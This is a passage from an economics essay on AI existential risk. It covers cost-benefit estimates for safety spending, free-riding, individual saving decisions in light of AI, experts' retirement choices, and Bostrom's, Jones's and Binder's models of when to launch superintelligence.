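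Gans thinks the only known way to deal with the danger from superintelligence is to slow AI down dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is worth too much. Lashkari makes the milder point that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. If so, people would have to wait longer for growth and medical advances, in addition to what a government spends on researchers. Jones's model of safety spending takes that growth and those advances as given. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a representative person would spend enormous sums to reduce the risk of extinction, and in some cases would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all.

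### A cheaper programme

Shulman and Thornley weigh the costs and benefits of measures to reduce the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and AI. These include vaccine research, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, and research into making AI systems do what people intend. Shulman and Thornley expect the whole programme to cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years.

They assume the programme would lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade, meaning one that kills at least five billion people, by 0.1 percentage points. Each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the programme would save about 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation. Valuing each life at $7 million, the lowest official figure, makes the benefit $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. About 80% of the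 life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone is $517 billion, still well above the cost. With a life valued at $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which they think more realistic, the benefits are over twenty times the cost.

Their estimate of what the programme would achieve is a judgement too. They defend it by asking the reader to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and accept that the measures would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one of them. The result also supports few conclusions about AI alone, because they allot at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance and most of the money to pandemics.

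On their cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.0015 percentage points, or about one chance in 65,000. Greaves and MacAskill's guess implies that the same money would lower the risk by at least 0.01 points, which is easily enough. In Jones's baseline, the first $10 billion lowers it by only about 0.00012 points, far less than the break-even figure. But Jones set his curve by what a whole year's output would buy, so it may understate what the first few billion could do while promising research still lacks funding.

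Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has estimated that the US government could justify spending up to $16.5 trillion to lower existential risk by one percentage point. That is $5 million for each of the 3.3 million American deaths the reduction would prevent in expectation. He thought the actual cost might be as little as $10 billion for the first percentage point and more than $100 billion for the next. If the reduction is spread over a century, $16.5 trillion is too high a value for people alive today, because many of them will die of other causes first.

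A reduction of one percentage point is large. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead estimates the value of cutting the risk by 1% of its size, which is only a hundredth of a percentage point if the risk is 1%.

### Who would pay?

The model does not specify who would do the spending. Chevalier considers national governments the natural candidates, each paying for its own citizens, and looks at what they have spent on asteroid defence. As with AI, one country's spending on asteroid defence protects everyone else too.

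By her rough estimate, the United States spent at most $3 billion over ten years and halved its risk from asteroids. That lowered each American's chance of dying in an impact during the decade by about 0.0012 percentage points, saving about 4,000 lives in expectation. The government paid about $750,000 per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model. Europe spent about half as much per head, and other countries spent almost nothing.

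Low spending doesn't prove that people put a low value on their lives. In a 2023 Pew Research Center poll, 60% of Americans said asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA. Chevalier suggests that voters may struggle to judge very small probabilities, and she expects this problem to be worse for AI, where the probability itself is disputed. When she wrote in September 2025, Congress and the president had kept planetary defence in the 2026 budget while cutting spending on AI risk.

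She also expects countries to free-ride, leaving the United States to pay for research that protects everyone. Shulman and Thornley's calculation partly answers this, because the programme passes their cost-benefit test even when only American lives are counted. A self-interested American would therefore want the United States to fund it even if no other country helped. A country of ten million people, even one as rich per person as the United States, would gain only about $20 billion from the same $400 billion programme, so it would have a strong reason to wait for others to pay. The United States would also need partners if the same reduction in risk cost $1 trillion, and Shulman and Thornley suggest that a group of countries could share the cost.

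Free-riding is a bigger problem if the best protection is to slow AI down. A country that funds safety research still has the results if others contribute nothing. But if it holds back its own companies, foreign rivals may speed up, which Chevalier warns could undo the reduction in risk. AI companies face the same problem. Jones described it to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company keeps racing because it expects the race to go on without it and thinks it may be safer than its rivals. Jones suggests a tax on the chips used for AI, which would make every company pay towards safety research.

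## Should a self-interested individual give up comfort to reduce the risk?

Chevalier expects a free-rider problem between countries. The problem is worse for a single person, who shares the benefit of her contribution with about eight billion others. Each person does best by letting the others contribute, even when they would all gain if everyone contributed.

### What the giver gets back

Suppose that spending $165 billion would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, with each dollar lowering it by the same amount. This assumed cost is one hundredth of Benjamin Todd's $16.5 trillion figure.

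The thirty-year-old skips a holiday and gives $1,000. Her gift lowers the risk by about 6 in 100 billion. If she values her life at $10 million, in line with the value of a statistical life, the reduction is worth about $0.0006 to her. It adds a tenth of a second to her expected life. But the gift lowers the risk for everyone else too, and at the same value per life, it is worth about $200,000 to the 330 million people in the United States combined.

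Even Todd's most hopeful figure, $10 billion a percentage point, would not justify giving on selfish grounds. She would get back one cent, and to break even she would need a price below $100,000 a percentage point. Being rich doesn't help much either. A billionaire who gave $1 billion at the original price would lower his own risk by 0.006 percentage points, which is worth the money only if he values his life at more than $16.5 trillion.

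Yet if 165 million people, about half the US population, gave $1,000 each, they would fund the whole project, and each would get a reduction in risk worth $100,000 to her. The table shows what one of them gains or loses.

| | All the others give | Nobody else gives |
|---|---|---|
| She gives $1,000 | gains $99,000 | loses $999.9994 |
| She keeps her money | gains $99,999.9994 | gains nothing |

She is $999.9994 better off keeping her money, whatever the others do. So hearing that everyone else has given is no reason for a selfish person to join them.

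### The same problem at the ballot box

Voting has the same structure. Suppose one vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a US presidential election, and the better candidate would make the average American $100 better off. The vote is then worth a thousandth of a cent to the voter and $3,300 to Americans as a whole.

In *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007), Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan base a theory of turnout on this difference. In a close election, doubling the number of voters roughly halves the chance that any one vote decides it, but also doubles the number of people the result affects. So as a country grows, the selfish value of a vote shrinks towards zero, while its value to someone who cares about her fellow citizens stays about the same. They conclude that a person with both selfish and social motives can rationally vote even in a very large election, and that the social motives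 will provide nearly all of her reason to do so.

If an hour at the polls costs her $20, voting is worthwhile once she gives each fellow American about 0.6% of the weight she gives herself. The $1,000 gift is worthwhile at 0.5%. On these assumed numbers, anyone altruistic enough to vote for other people's sake also has reason to give. The estimate for the gift is much shakier, because the effect of $1,000 of safety research is unknown, unlike the effect of a vote. Many people also vote out of habit or duty, so their voting is weak evidence of how much they care about strangers.

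### What passes the selfish test

Political support benefits her slightly more than giving does. A law that made those 165 million people pay $1,000 each would be worth $99,000 to her, so one chance in ten million of bringing it about is worth a cent. That is sixteen times what she gets from the gift, but it is too little to justify a selfish person's trip to the polls. It gives her a reason to vote for the law only if she is already in the booth. A legislator with a one-in-a-hundred chance of deciding the matter has about $990 at stake, which is enough to justify spending an afternoon on it.

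A binding agreement is in her interest because it makes everyone else pay too. She would prefer to be exempt, so it has to be compulsory. It also has to raise the money. As Chevalier recounts, Congress passed a law in 2005 requiring NASA to find and track at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger by 2020, but left the project largely unfunded. Serious work on deflecting asteroids began only in 2015.

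She may also take a job in AI safety if it pays well or she enjoys it. The job's effect on her own survival hardly matters, because even a career that did as much good as $10 million of donations would be worth about $6 to her in lower risk. Similarly, if a company offers a selfish engineer an extra $100,000 to speed up a risky AI project, accepting leaves her worse off only if her own work raises the risk by more than a percentage point. Self-interest therefore gives most people in the industry no reason to turn down such work, even if refusing together would make them all safer.

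Precautions that protect only the person who takes them have no free-rider problem. A store of food might help her survive a pandemic, but not an extinction event. Savings are the most common precaution of this kind, and AI may change how much she needs to save.

### Reasons to save less

Deciding whether to live comfortably now is partly deciding how much to save. Suppose the thirty-year-old will work for forty years and then be retired for twenty, and that her savings earn no interest. Suppose too that an extra dollar is worth half as much to her when she is spending twice as much. If she is sure to reach retirement, she should spend the same amount every year, which means saving a third of her pay.

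Now let *p* be the chance that humanity survives into her retirement, and assume that any catastrophe would come just as she stops work. She should then plan to spend *p* times as much per year in retirement as during her career, which means saving *p*/(2 + *p*) of her pay.

| Chance that humanity survives | Share of pay to save |
|---|---|
| 100% | 33% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% |

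A 10% risk of extinction would justify only slightly more comfort now for a self-interested person. At the 1% risk in Jones's baseline, the change is about 0.2 percentage points of the person's pay. She would have to put the risk at about 50% before she should live very differently.

Expecting abundance also weakens the motive to save. If AI is going to make everyone far richer, a dollar put away now takes something from her while she is relatively poor and gives it to her when she hardly needs it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, combine the two reasons. Whether people expect extinction or explosive growth, they will want to save less and borrow more, so the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) has to rise until enough of them are willing to lend. In the simplest case,

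*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth of consumption and *σ* measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. The term *ρ* covers pure time preference and the yearly chance of extinction. With *σ* at 1 and *ρ* at 1%, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues take as their mark of transformative AI, gives 31%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would add about five points by itself.

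The ten-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022, which Chow and colleagues considered incompatible with explosive growth in the following decade. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) summarizes their conclusion that investors did not expect transformative AI for some time.

Interest rates also affect how much a single saver should save. If everyone came to expect extinction and rates rose to match, the higher return would make up for the chance of never enjoying the money. In the simple model these two effects cancel exactly, so a person who agreed with the market would have no reason to change her plans. She should save less only if she thinks extinction or abundance is more likely than other investors do.

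There is decent evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues describe a study in Malawi, where a new AIDS treatment that lengthened lives led people to save more and spend more on education. In another Malawian study, people invested more in farming and livestock after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to about sixty, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies concern people's own deaths, after which they could still leave money to their children. Extinction would take away that reason to save as well. Chow and colleagues found little research on how people respond to dangers that a whole population shares.

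The argument from abundance has exceptions that the argument from extinction lacks. If people care only about how their spending compares with their neighbours', then growth that makes everyone richer gives them no reason to save less. New products could also keep money valuable to people who are already rich, a point Chow and colleagues credit to the economist Philip Trammell. For example, someone who might be able to buy an extra 700 years of life at age seventy should want to have some money left by then.

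### Reasons to save more

AI could also take away her income without killing her. Suppose it ends her paid work after twenty years instead of forty, and she has no other income. Twenty years of pay then have to cover sixty years of life, so she should save two-thirds of it, twice as much as before. So a serious fear of losing her job should affect her saving far more than fear of a 10% chance of extinction.

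Wealth may matter more once AI does most of the work. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a transition in which income moves from workers to the households that control AI systems, and each household's share depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households therefore compete to build wealth before then, accepting lower productive returns on their capital. In the model, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. A jump in interest rates could therefore mean either that people had given up on the future or that they were competing for a share of it.

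Trammell goes further in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, written with Dwarkesh Patel. They argue that once AI makes capital a true substitute for labour, almost everything will eventually belong to those who were wealthiest at the time of the change, or their heirs, and among them to those who save most. They think only a global and highly progressive tax on capital could prevent this, unless the rich become unusually generous. Albrecht replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that, by most estimates, firms cannot easily replace workers with capital, which is why returns on capital have fallen whenever societies accumulated more of it. But those estimates come from economies that needed workers, while Trammell and Patel are describing an economy in which AI can replace them. Even if Trammell and Patel are right, a self-interested person may not mind owning a tiny share of an enormous economy,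 as long as it is enough to live well on.

One commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* promises "thousandfold returns" to investors in AI companies, chips and data centres. If that were true, a small investment would pay for a whole retirement, so the promise is no reason to save a large part of one's income. Such returns are also far from certain. Chow and colleagues point out that extinction would make shares worthless, that a government might take over a company with such powerful technology, and that higher interest rates reduce what future profits are worth today. They cannot say whether the prospect of transformative AI should push average share prices up or down.

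### What people are doing

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of US adults surveyed in June 2026 thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024.

*How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) found that workers who worried about losing their own job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than other workers to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings over the next year, after allowing for income, age and other differences. This is contrary to the standard theory that workers who fear for their jobs should save more. The findings come from employed respondents in a nationally representative survey of about 1,300 US household heads. The proportion of these workers who expected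 to save a smaller share rose from 11% in December 2024 to 21% in December 2025.

Probably few of them were deciding to enjoy themselves while they could. Among workers who could afford less than they could a year earlier, 35% expected to save less, compared with 11% of the rest. Chapleau and colleagues suggest that the worried workers may already have been short of money or expected to be soon. They also define saving as money neither spent nor invested, so a worker who moved her savings into shares might count as saving less. The survey covered plans and jobs, so it can't show whether anyone actually spends more for fear of extinction.

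The only evidence for that is anecdotal. In August 2025, Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* relayed reports about two prominent figures in AI safety. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had stopped saving because, he said, "I just don't expect the world to be around". Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety also expected humanity to be gone by the time he retired, although Tangermann does not report that he had stopped saving. Business Insider later asked six specialists about their finances, and Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* summarizes their answers.

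| Specialist | Estimated chance of catastrophe or extinction from AI | Retirement saving |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% over the next century, unless humanity changes course | Continues |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% in his lifetime | Continues to plan for it |
| Nate Soares | Over 50% within ten years | Has stopped |
| David Krueger | Over 50%, perhaps within five years | Spends no time planning it |
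| Adam Gleave | 15% over several decades | Has increased |
| Andreas Kirsch | Considers extinction possible | Unchanged |

Six people are too few to prove much, but how much they save has no obvious relation to how pessimistic they are. Yampolskiy is the most pessimistic and still saves as much as he can, because he sees a 0.1% chance of survival and would rather not be poor if that happens. That is a good reason to save something, but at those odds the formula above gives a savings rate of 0.05% of his pay. His estimate covers a hundred years, so his chance of living to retire could be much better than 0.1%, which would justify saving more. Ημέρα's *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026), a Greek account of the same interviews, adds that he avoids luxuries and won't invest directly in laboratories that build advanced AI. Mowshowitz saves partly for his and his family's peace of mind, which he gets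 now whatever happens later.

Gleave is saving more because he fears that AI will take his work. Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen* reports that about half of his investments are in broad global share indexes, and that he also invests in chipmakers and other companies that could profit from AI. His investments would do well if AI ended his wages. If AI disappoints, he will lose money, but he expects to have many years of wages to earn it back.

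Elon Musk gives the opposite advice. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reports that he expects such abundance that ordinary retirement saving will be unnecessary. Olivia Mitchell, who studies pensions at the Wharton School, replied that nothing guarantees the new wealth will reach everyone, according to Dagens PS. Mitchell's objection is the important one for a self-interested person without much capital, because spending instead of saving could leave that person poor for decades if Musk is wrong, which is worse than missing some holidays by saving if he is right.

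Krueger has also turned down lucrative jobs in the AI industry and chosen not to have children. Giving up that income is hard to justify as self-interest, because one person's career does so little for their own safety. He told Business Insider that he had devoted his life to the effort, which sounds much more like altruism.

### Is comfort what she should want?

So far, we have treated giving up comfort as purely a loss to the giver. But a selfish person might have reason to help people if doing so made her happier, regardless of how it affected her chances of survival.

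In *Spending Money on Others Promotes Happiness*, Dunn, Aknin and Norton (2008) gave 46 people $5 or $20 in the morning and randomly assigned them to spend it on themselves or on someone else. That evening, those who had spent it on someone else were happier, and the amount made no difference. Because the experiment was small, Aknin and colleagues (2020) ran much larger, preregistered ones in *Does Spending Money on Others Promote Happiness?* Among 712 students, those who bought something for a stranger in need felt happier afterwards than those who bought something for themselves. But when 1,950 adults recalled spending money on themselves or on others, which they recalled made no difference to their happiness. In a more engaging version of the recall task, with 5,199 people, remembering a purchase for someone else had a small positive effect.

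*Happy to Help?* (Curry et al., 2018) combined 27 experiments on acts of kindness, with about 4,000 participants in total. The average benefit to the person being kind was 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to above about 61% of it. That effect is worth having, but most such experiments measure mood soon after small acts, so we can't infer from them whether giving away a tenth of one's income for forty years makes someone happier over a lifetime.

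A sense of purpose may be a better selfish reason to give than a good mood. *Purpose in Life and Its Relationship to All-Cause Mortality and Cardiovascular Events* (Cohen, Bavishi and Rozanski, 2016) pooled ten studies of about 136,000 people and found that those with a stronger sense of purpose were about 17% less likely to die during the studies. If purpose caused the whole difference, it would add roughly two years to a typical life, compared with a tenth of a second from the $1,000 gift. But purpose may not be the cause, because good health makes it easier to have a purpose, and statistical adjustments for health are never complete.

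None of this favours AI safety in particular. The 2008 experiment suggests that a $5 present can make the giver as happy as a $20 one, and the students in the larger experiment knew whom they were helping. A donor to AI safety will probably never learn whether her money prevented anything. Someone who wants the pleasure of giving would do better to give small presents to people she can see, and someone who wants a purpose can find it in teaching, music or raising a child. If she finds AI safety work absorbing, she has a selfish reason to choose it, but she would have the same reason even if the work did not reduce the risk.

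## Does self-interest favour building superintelligence sooner?

A selfish person can do almost nothing about AI risk with her own money, but she can have a preference about how fast governments and companies should develop AI. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, might kill her, but if it arrives in time, it might also cure whatever would otherwise kill her.

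An impartial longtermist has little reason to hurry. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, from an impersonal point of view, even very long delays in technology can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. If humanity could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would use up 1% of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by about one percentage point or more.

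People alive today can't wait even a hundred years for superintelligence, and about 170,000 of them die every day. In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist and finds that moving quickly is often better for them. He leaves the impersonal side of the question for later work.

### The break-even risk

Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to risky heart surgery. The patient may die during the operation, but she will die soon without it, and if it succeeds she gains many years.

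In his simplest model, the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, he assumes, medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With *x* as the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

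(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. To allow for the quality of life, let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is then better when

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀)

If life after the launch is twice as good, the break-even risk rises from 97.1% to 98.6%.

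The result depends mostly on the 1,400 years. Bostrom finds that if superintelligence added only twenty years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. Bostrom also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only one person in ten did, and the rest lived their ordinary 40 years, the average person's break-even risk would be 77%. If one in a hundred did, it would be 25%. So a self-interested person without money or influence has to consider who will control the technology as well as whether it will work.

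### Waiting for a safer launch

People can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom models this by letting the risk of a failed launch fall by a fixed proportion each year. Everyone meanwhile faces a 2.5% yearly risk of dying from ordinary causes, which is what a life expectancy of 40 years implies. If *p*₀ is the risk of launching today and *r* is the rate at which it falls (about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year), the best time to wait is

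*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

and if this comes out negative, people should launch at once. The table gives some of his results.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% | Risk today 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
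| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The longest waits make sense when the risk starts high and falls slowly, but still fast enough for waiting to help. If the risk falls quickly, a long wait is unnecessary.

The formula also implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), whatever its starting level. If the risk falls by 10% a year, this threshold is about 19%. At that point, another year's research would make the launch about two percentage points safer, but 2.5% of people would die during the year. About four in five of them would have survived a launch, so the delay would lower the overall chance of survival by about two points, offsetting the gain.

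Suppose launching superintelligence today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and this risk falls by 10% a year. Launching now gives the average person alive today about 700 expected years of life. Waiting nine years, the best policy for them, raises this to about 910, but the launch would still have a nearly one in five chance of killing everyone. Waiting fifty years lowers their expected years to about 430, because most of them would be dead by then.

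### What impatience does

These results give a year of life in 3000 the same weight as one in 2027. A self-interested person may value the later year much less, either from pure time preference or because she expects to have little psychological connection to the person she will be by then.

If the discount rate and the yearly risk of death are both constant, a life is worth 1/(discount rate + yearly risk) undiscounted years. Applying this formula to Bostrom's figures gives the break-even risks for launching superintelligence now rather than never.

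| Yearly discount rate | Worth of an average of 40 more years | Worth of an average of 1,400 more years | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| 1% | 29 | 93 | 69% |
| 3% | 18 | 33 | 44% |
| 5% | 13 | 20 | 32% |

A person who cares less about her distant future should be more cautious about AI, because nearly all of what she could gain from a successful launch lies centuries away, while what she could lose is in the near future. If she gave full weight to the next hundred years and none to anything later, her break-even risk would be just under 60%. People for whom prudential longtermism is true have the most reason to gamble, because most of their expected well-being lies in the far future.

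If life after the launch is no better than life before, discounting has a similar effect on how long to wait. But Bostrom points out that if life afterwards would be much better, discounting makes a person want to launch sooner, because she is impatient for the better life to begin. The table applies his formulas to a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Yearly discount rate | Best wait if life is equally good afterwards | Best wait if life is twice as good afterwards |
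|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

At this rate of safety progress, the effect of discounting reverses once life after the launch is about 23% better than life now. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, life would have to become about 3.4 times as good. This reversal does not occur in the choice between launching now and never launching. Even if life after the launch would be twice as good, a 3% discount rate lowers the break-even risk from 98.6% to about 72%.

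### Are 1,400 years worth 35 times as much as 40?

Few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom takes this as a sign that extra years are worth less to someone who already has many. He uses a formula from health economics in which a life's value is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74. Someone with these preferences would need about a 60% chance of winning to take the bet. She would value 1,400 years 14 times as much as 40 years, although 1,400 years is 35 times as long. If she did not discount future years, she would accept up to about a 93% risk of death for the chance to live 1,400 years instead of 40.

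In Bostrom's results, the same formula makes the best wait somewhat longer. With a 3% discount rate, life twice as good after superintelligence and a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, it rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years. But the power of 0.74 comes from research on lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows whether it would hold for a life of 1,400 years.

Some people think that living to about seventy is enough. On that view, a young person could lose decades if a launch failed and would gain little from the extra years if it succeeded, so she should want to wait much longer. Bostrom suspects that seventy years seem enough only because old age now brings illness, loneliness and loss. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. These patients valued the time they had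 left, but the study doesn't show that they would have wanted another thousand years.

### The old and the young

Giving everyone the same 2.5% yearly risk of death hides a conflict between age groups. Suppose instead that a person's yearly risk is 0.13% at thirty and doubles every ten years, so a thirty-year-old can expect to live about fifty more years. The table shows how long people of different ages should want to wait, without discounting, if the risk of a failed launch is 50% today and falls by 10% a year.

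| Age today | Best wait | Risk when they would launch |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 22 years | 5% |
| 50 | 14 years | 11% |
| 70 | 7 years | 24% |
| 80 | 4 years | 33% |

The thirty-year-old will probably still be alive in twenty years, so she loses little by waiting, while the eighty-year-old may never get another chance. A launch that suits the eighty-year-old exposes the thirty-year-old to more than six times the risk she would choose for herself.

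Illness, like old age, gives people reason to want an earlier launch. Bostrom adds that the same is true of people who are poor or miserable, because they have less to lose and more to gain. If society gives extra weight to the interests of the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, the best launch date for society as a whole is earlier. Poor countries have younger populations, but according to Bostrom their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

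He also describes how a series of reasonable delays could go on forever. Suppose the decision-makers are always healthy and fairly young, and so want to wait a few more decades. Once those decades have passed, their successors will have the same reason to wait.

*Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents*, a LessWrong forum post, considers a 55-year-old choosing between a 50% risk of extinction today and a 1% risk in 70 years. It argues that taking the 50% risk may make sense for a selfish person but would be abhorrent to anyone who counted the enormous number of future lives at stake.

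On the mortality figures above, a 55-year-old has about 28 years left, and by Bostrom's estimate the gamble gives her 700. But if she discounts her future by 5% a year, the gamble is worth only about 10 undiscounted years to her and waiting is worth at least 12, so she should wait. She would also do better with a launch date between the two extremes. If the risk fell steadily from 50% to 1% over the 70 years, the best time for her would be after about 13 years, when the risk would be 24%.

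The post also mentions the danger that AI might create a world of immense suffering. A selfish person who feared being trapped in one might refuse the gamble. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50%, and some failed launches would instead give her 1,400 years as bad as the good years would be good. Without discounting, the gamble would stop being worthwhile once the chance of those terrible years exceeded about 24%. Worse or longer torment would lower that figure. Bostrom's main models treat death as the worst outcome.

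### Fast first, then slow

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once a system capable of becoming superintelligent exists, because researchers can then study that system and use it to help with their work. He assumes a burst of very rapid progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, then several slower years, and finally very slow progress that continues indefinitely.

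If that is right, a year of caution is worth most just after the system has been built. In many of his scenarios, the best plan for existing people is what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth": develop the system quickly, then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. In some, they should speed up development to reach the productive stage of safety research sooner, even though they will pause later.

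The pause should also depend on what researchers find. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, but researchers can test it repeatedly as they improve it. A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system, but a single test does little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, since those systems pass 90% and 80% of the time. The best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and wait longer after failures. In most cases the expected pause is still short.

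The advice to hurry and then pause depends on a burst of safety progress that Bostrom assumes but nobody has measured. It also requires people to stop when they have the most to lose by stopping. A company with a finished system and a rival a few months behind would have strong reasons to skip the pause, and because it had hurried, it would have less safety research to rely on.

Bostrom acknowledges that nobody has full control over the timing. He thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading developer uses up some of its lead, because this requires no new enforcement authority and ends when competitors catch up. But he notes that the leader may be only a few months ahead. Government bans could last longer, but he warns that they might push development into secret or military projects, or become permanent. He concludes that his models do not by themselves support any particular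 policy.

### Is wealth worth the risk?

Superintelligence might also make people much richer. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how much existential risk a society should accept for faster growth. He considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone.

The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, society should accept a risk of up to about a third. If the benefit shrinks faster than that, the acceptable risk drops to 2% or less.

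Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), a forum post that summarizes and extends the paper, helps explain the difference. Surveys suggest that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's average consumption. In one of Jones's steeper cases, the well-being from a year of life could never be worth more than seven times today's annual consumption, however rich people became. Unlimited wealth would therefore improve each year of life by less than a sixth. Even if the alternative were no growth at all, that improvement would justify at most a 14% risk of death. Ordinary growth will supply some of the improvement anyway, which lowers the acceptable risk further.

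Jones finds that if AI also halved the death rate, a society with steeply diminishing returns to income should accept a risk of about 25% of dying from AI, because a lower risk of dying from causes such as cancer can make up for it. In both his analysis and Bostrom's, the selfish case for speed depends mainly on living longer.

This result holds in Jones's model even when society gives later generations full weight, which may surprise longtermists. It holds because the model compares using AI permanently with never using it, and never using it would leave every later generation with the higher death rate. If society can instead wait for a safer system and then use it, later generations will get nearly all the benefit with much less risk.

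Houlden adds the option of a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk of AI causing extinction from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on how strongly society discounts the future and how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. At best, the pause raises the value of the future by about 3.3%, but in other cases it lowers that value by around 0.4% because people have to wait for growth.

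Another objection, from a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, is that the model ignores the possible settlement of space, and with it most of what humanity could lose, so it makes options that risk extinction look far too good. This matters to a longtermist, but it matters to a self-interested person only if she expects to be alive when space is settled.

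### What an impartial longtermist would do

Bostrom describes an earlier model by Binder (2021) that weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the danger that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered virus, destroys humanity while it waits. Binder looks for the launch time that maximizes the chance that humanity survives and reaches a good future. That time comes when the chance of a successful launch is rising, in percentage terms, only as fast as the chance of surviving until launch is falling.

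If the risk of a failed launch falls at rate *r* and the yearly risk of extinction from other causes is *h*, people should launch when the launch risk has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *r*). This is almost the same as the rule for existing people. The main difference is that Binder uses humanity's yearly risk of extinction, while Bostrom uses the average person's yearly risk of death.

The average person's annual risk of death is 2.5%. Suppose humanity's annual risk of extinction is 0.1%, and the risk that a launch fails starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Existing people should then launch after about nine years, when the risk of failure is 19%. The impartial longtermist should wait about 38 years, until that risk is just under 1%. If the risk of failure fell by only 1% a year, existing people should launch at once, and the longtermist should wait about 170 years.

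At the current death rate, about 1.8 billion people would die from ordinary causes during the additional 28 years. But waiting would raise humanity's chance of survival by about 15 percentage points, even after allowing for 28 more years of danger from other causes. On Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate of 100 trillion future people, that would save about 15 trillion lives in expectation, more than eight thousand times the number lost during the wait. A longtermist can therefore agree with Bostrom on all the facts and still reject the nine-year wait as too short.

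She should not wait forever, because some other disaster might come first. If she thought humanity faced a 1% yearly risk from other causes, she would launch when the risk from launching was about 9%. A government that feared nuclear attack might use a similar figure for its own country's survival, and so launch before humanity as a whole should want it to.

Binder warns that publishing a safety technique could therefore do harm. If the technique lowered the risk from 12% to 8%, that government would launch immediately, while humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1%. But in the simple model, the government would have launched anyway once the risk fell to 9%, so the technique makes its launch slightly safer. Binder's warning applies only if a more careful group could have launched first, or if something else would have stopped the government in the meantime.

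### If AI replaced us

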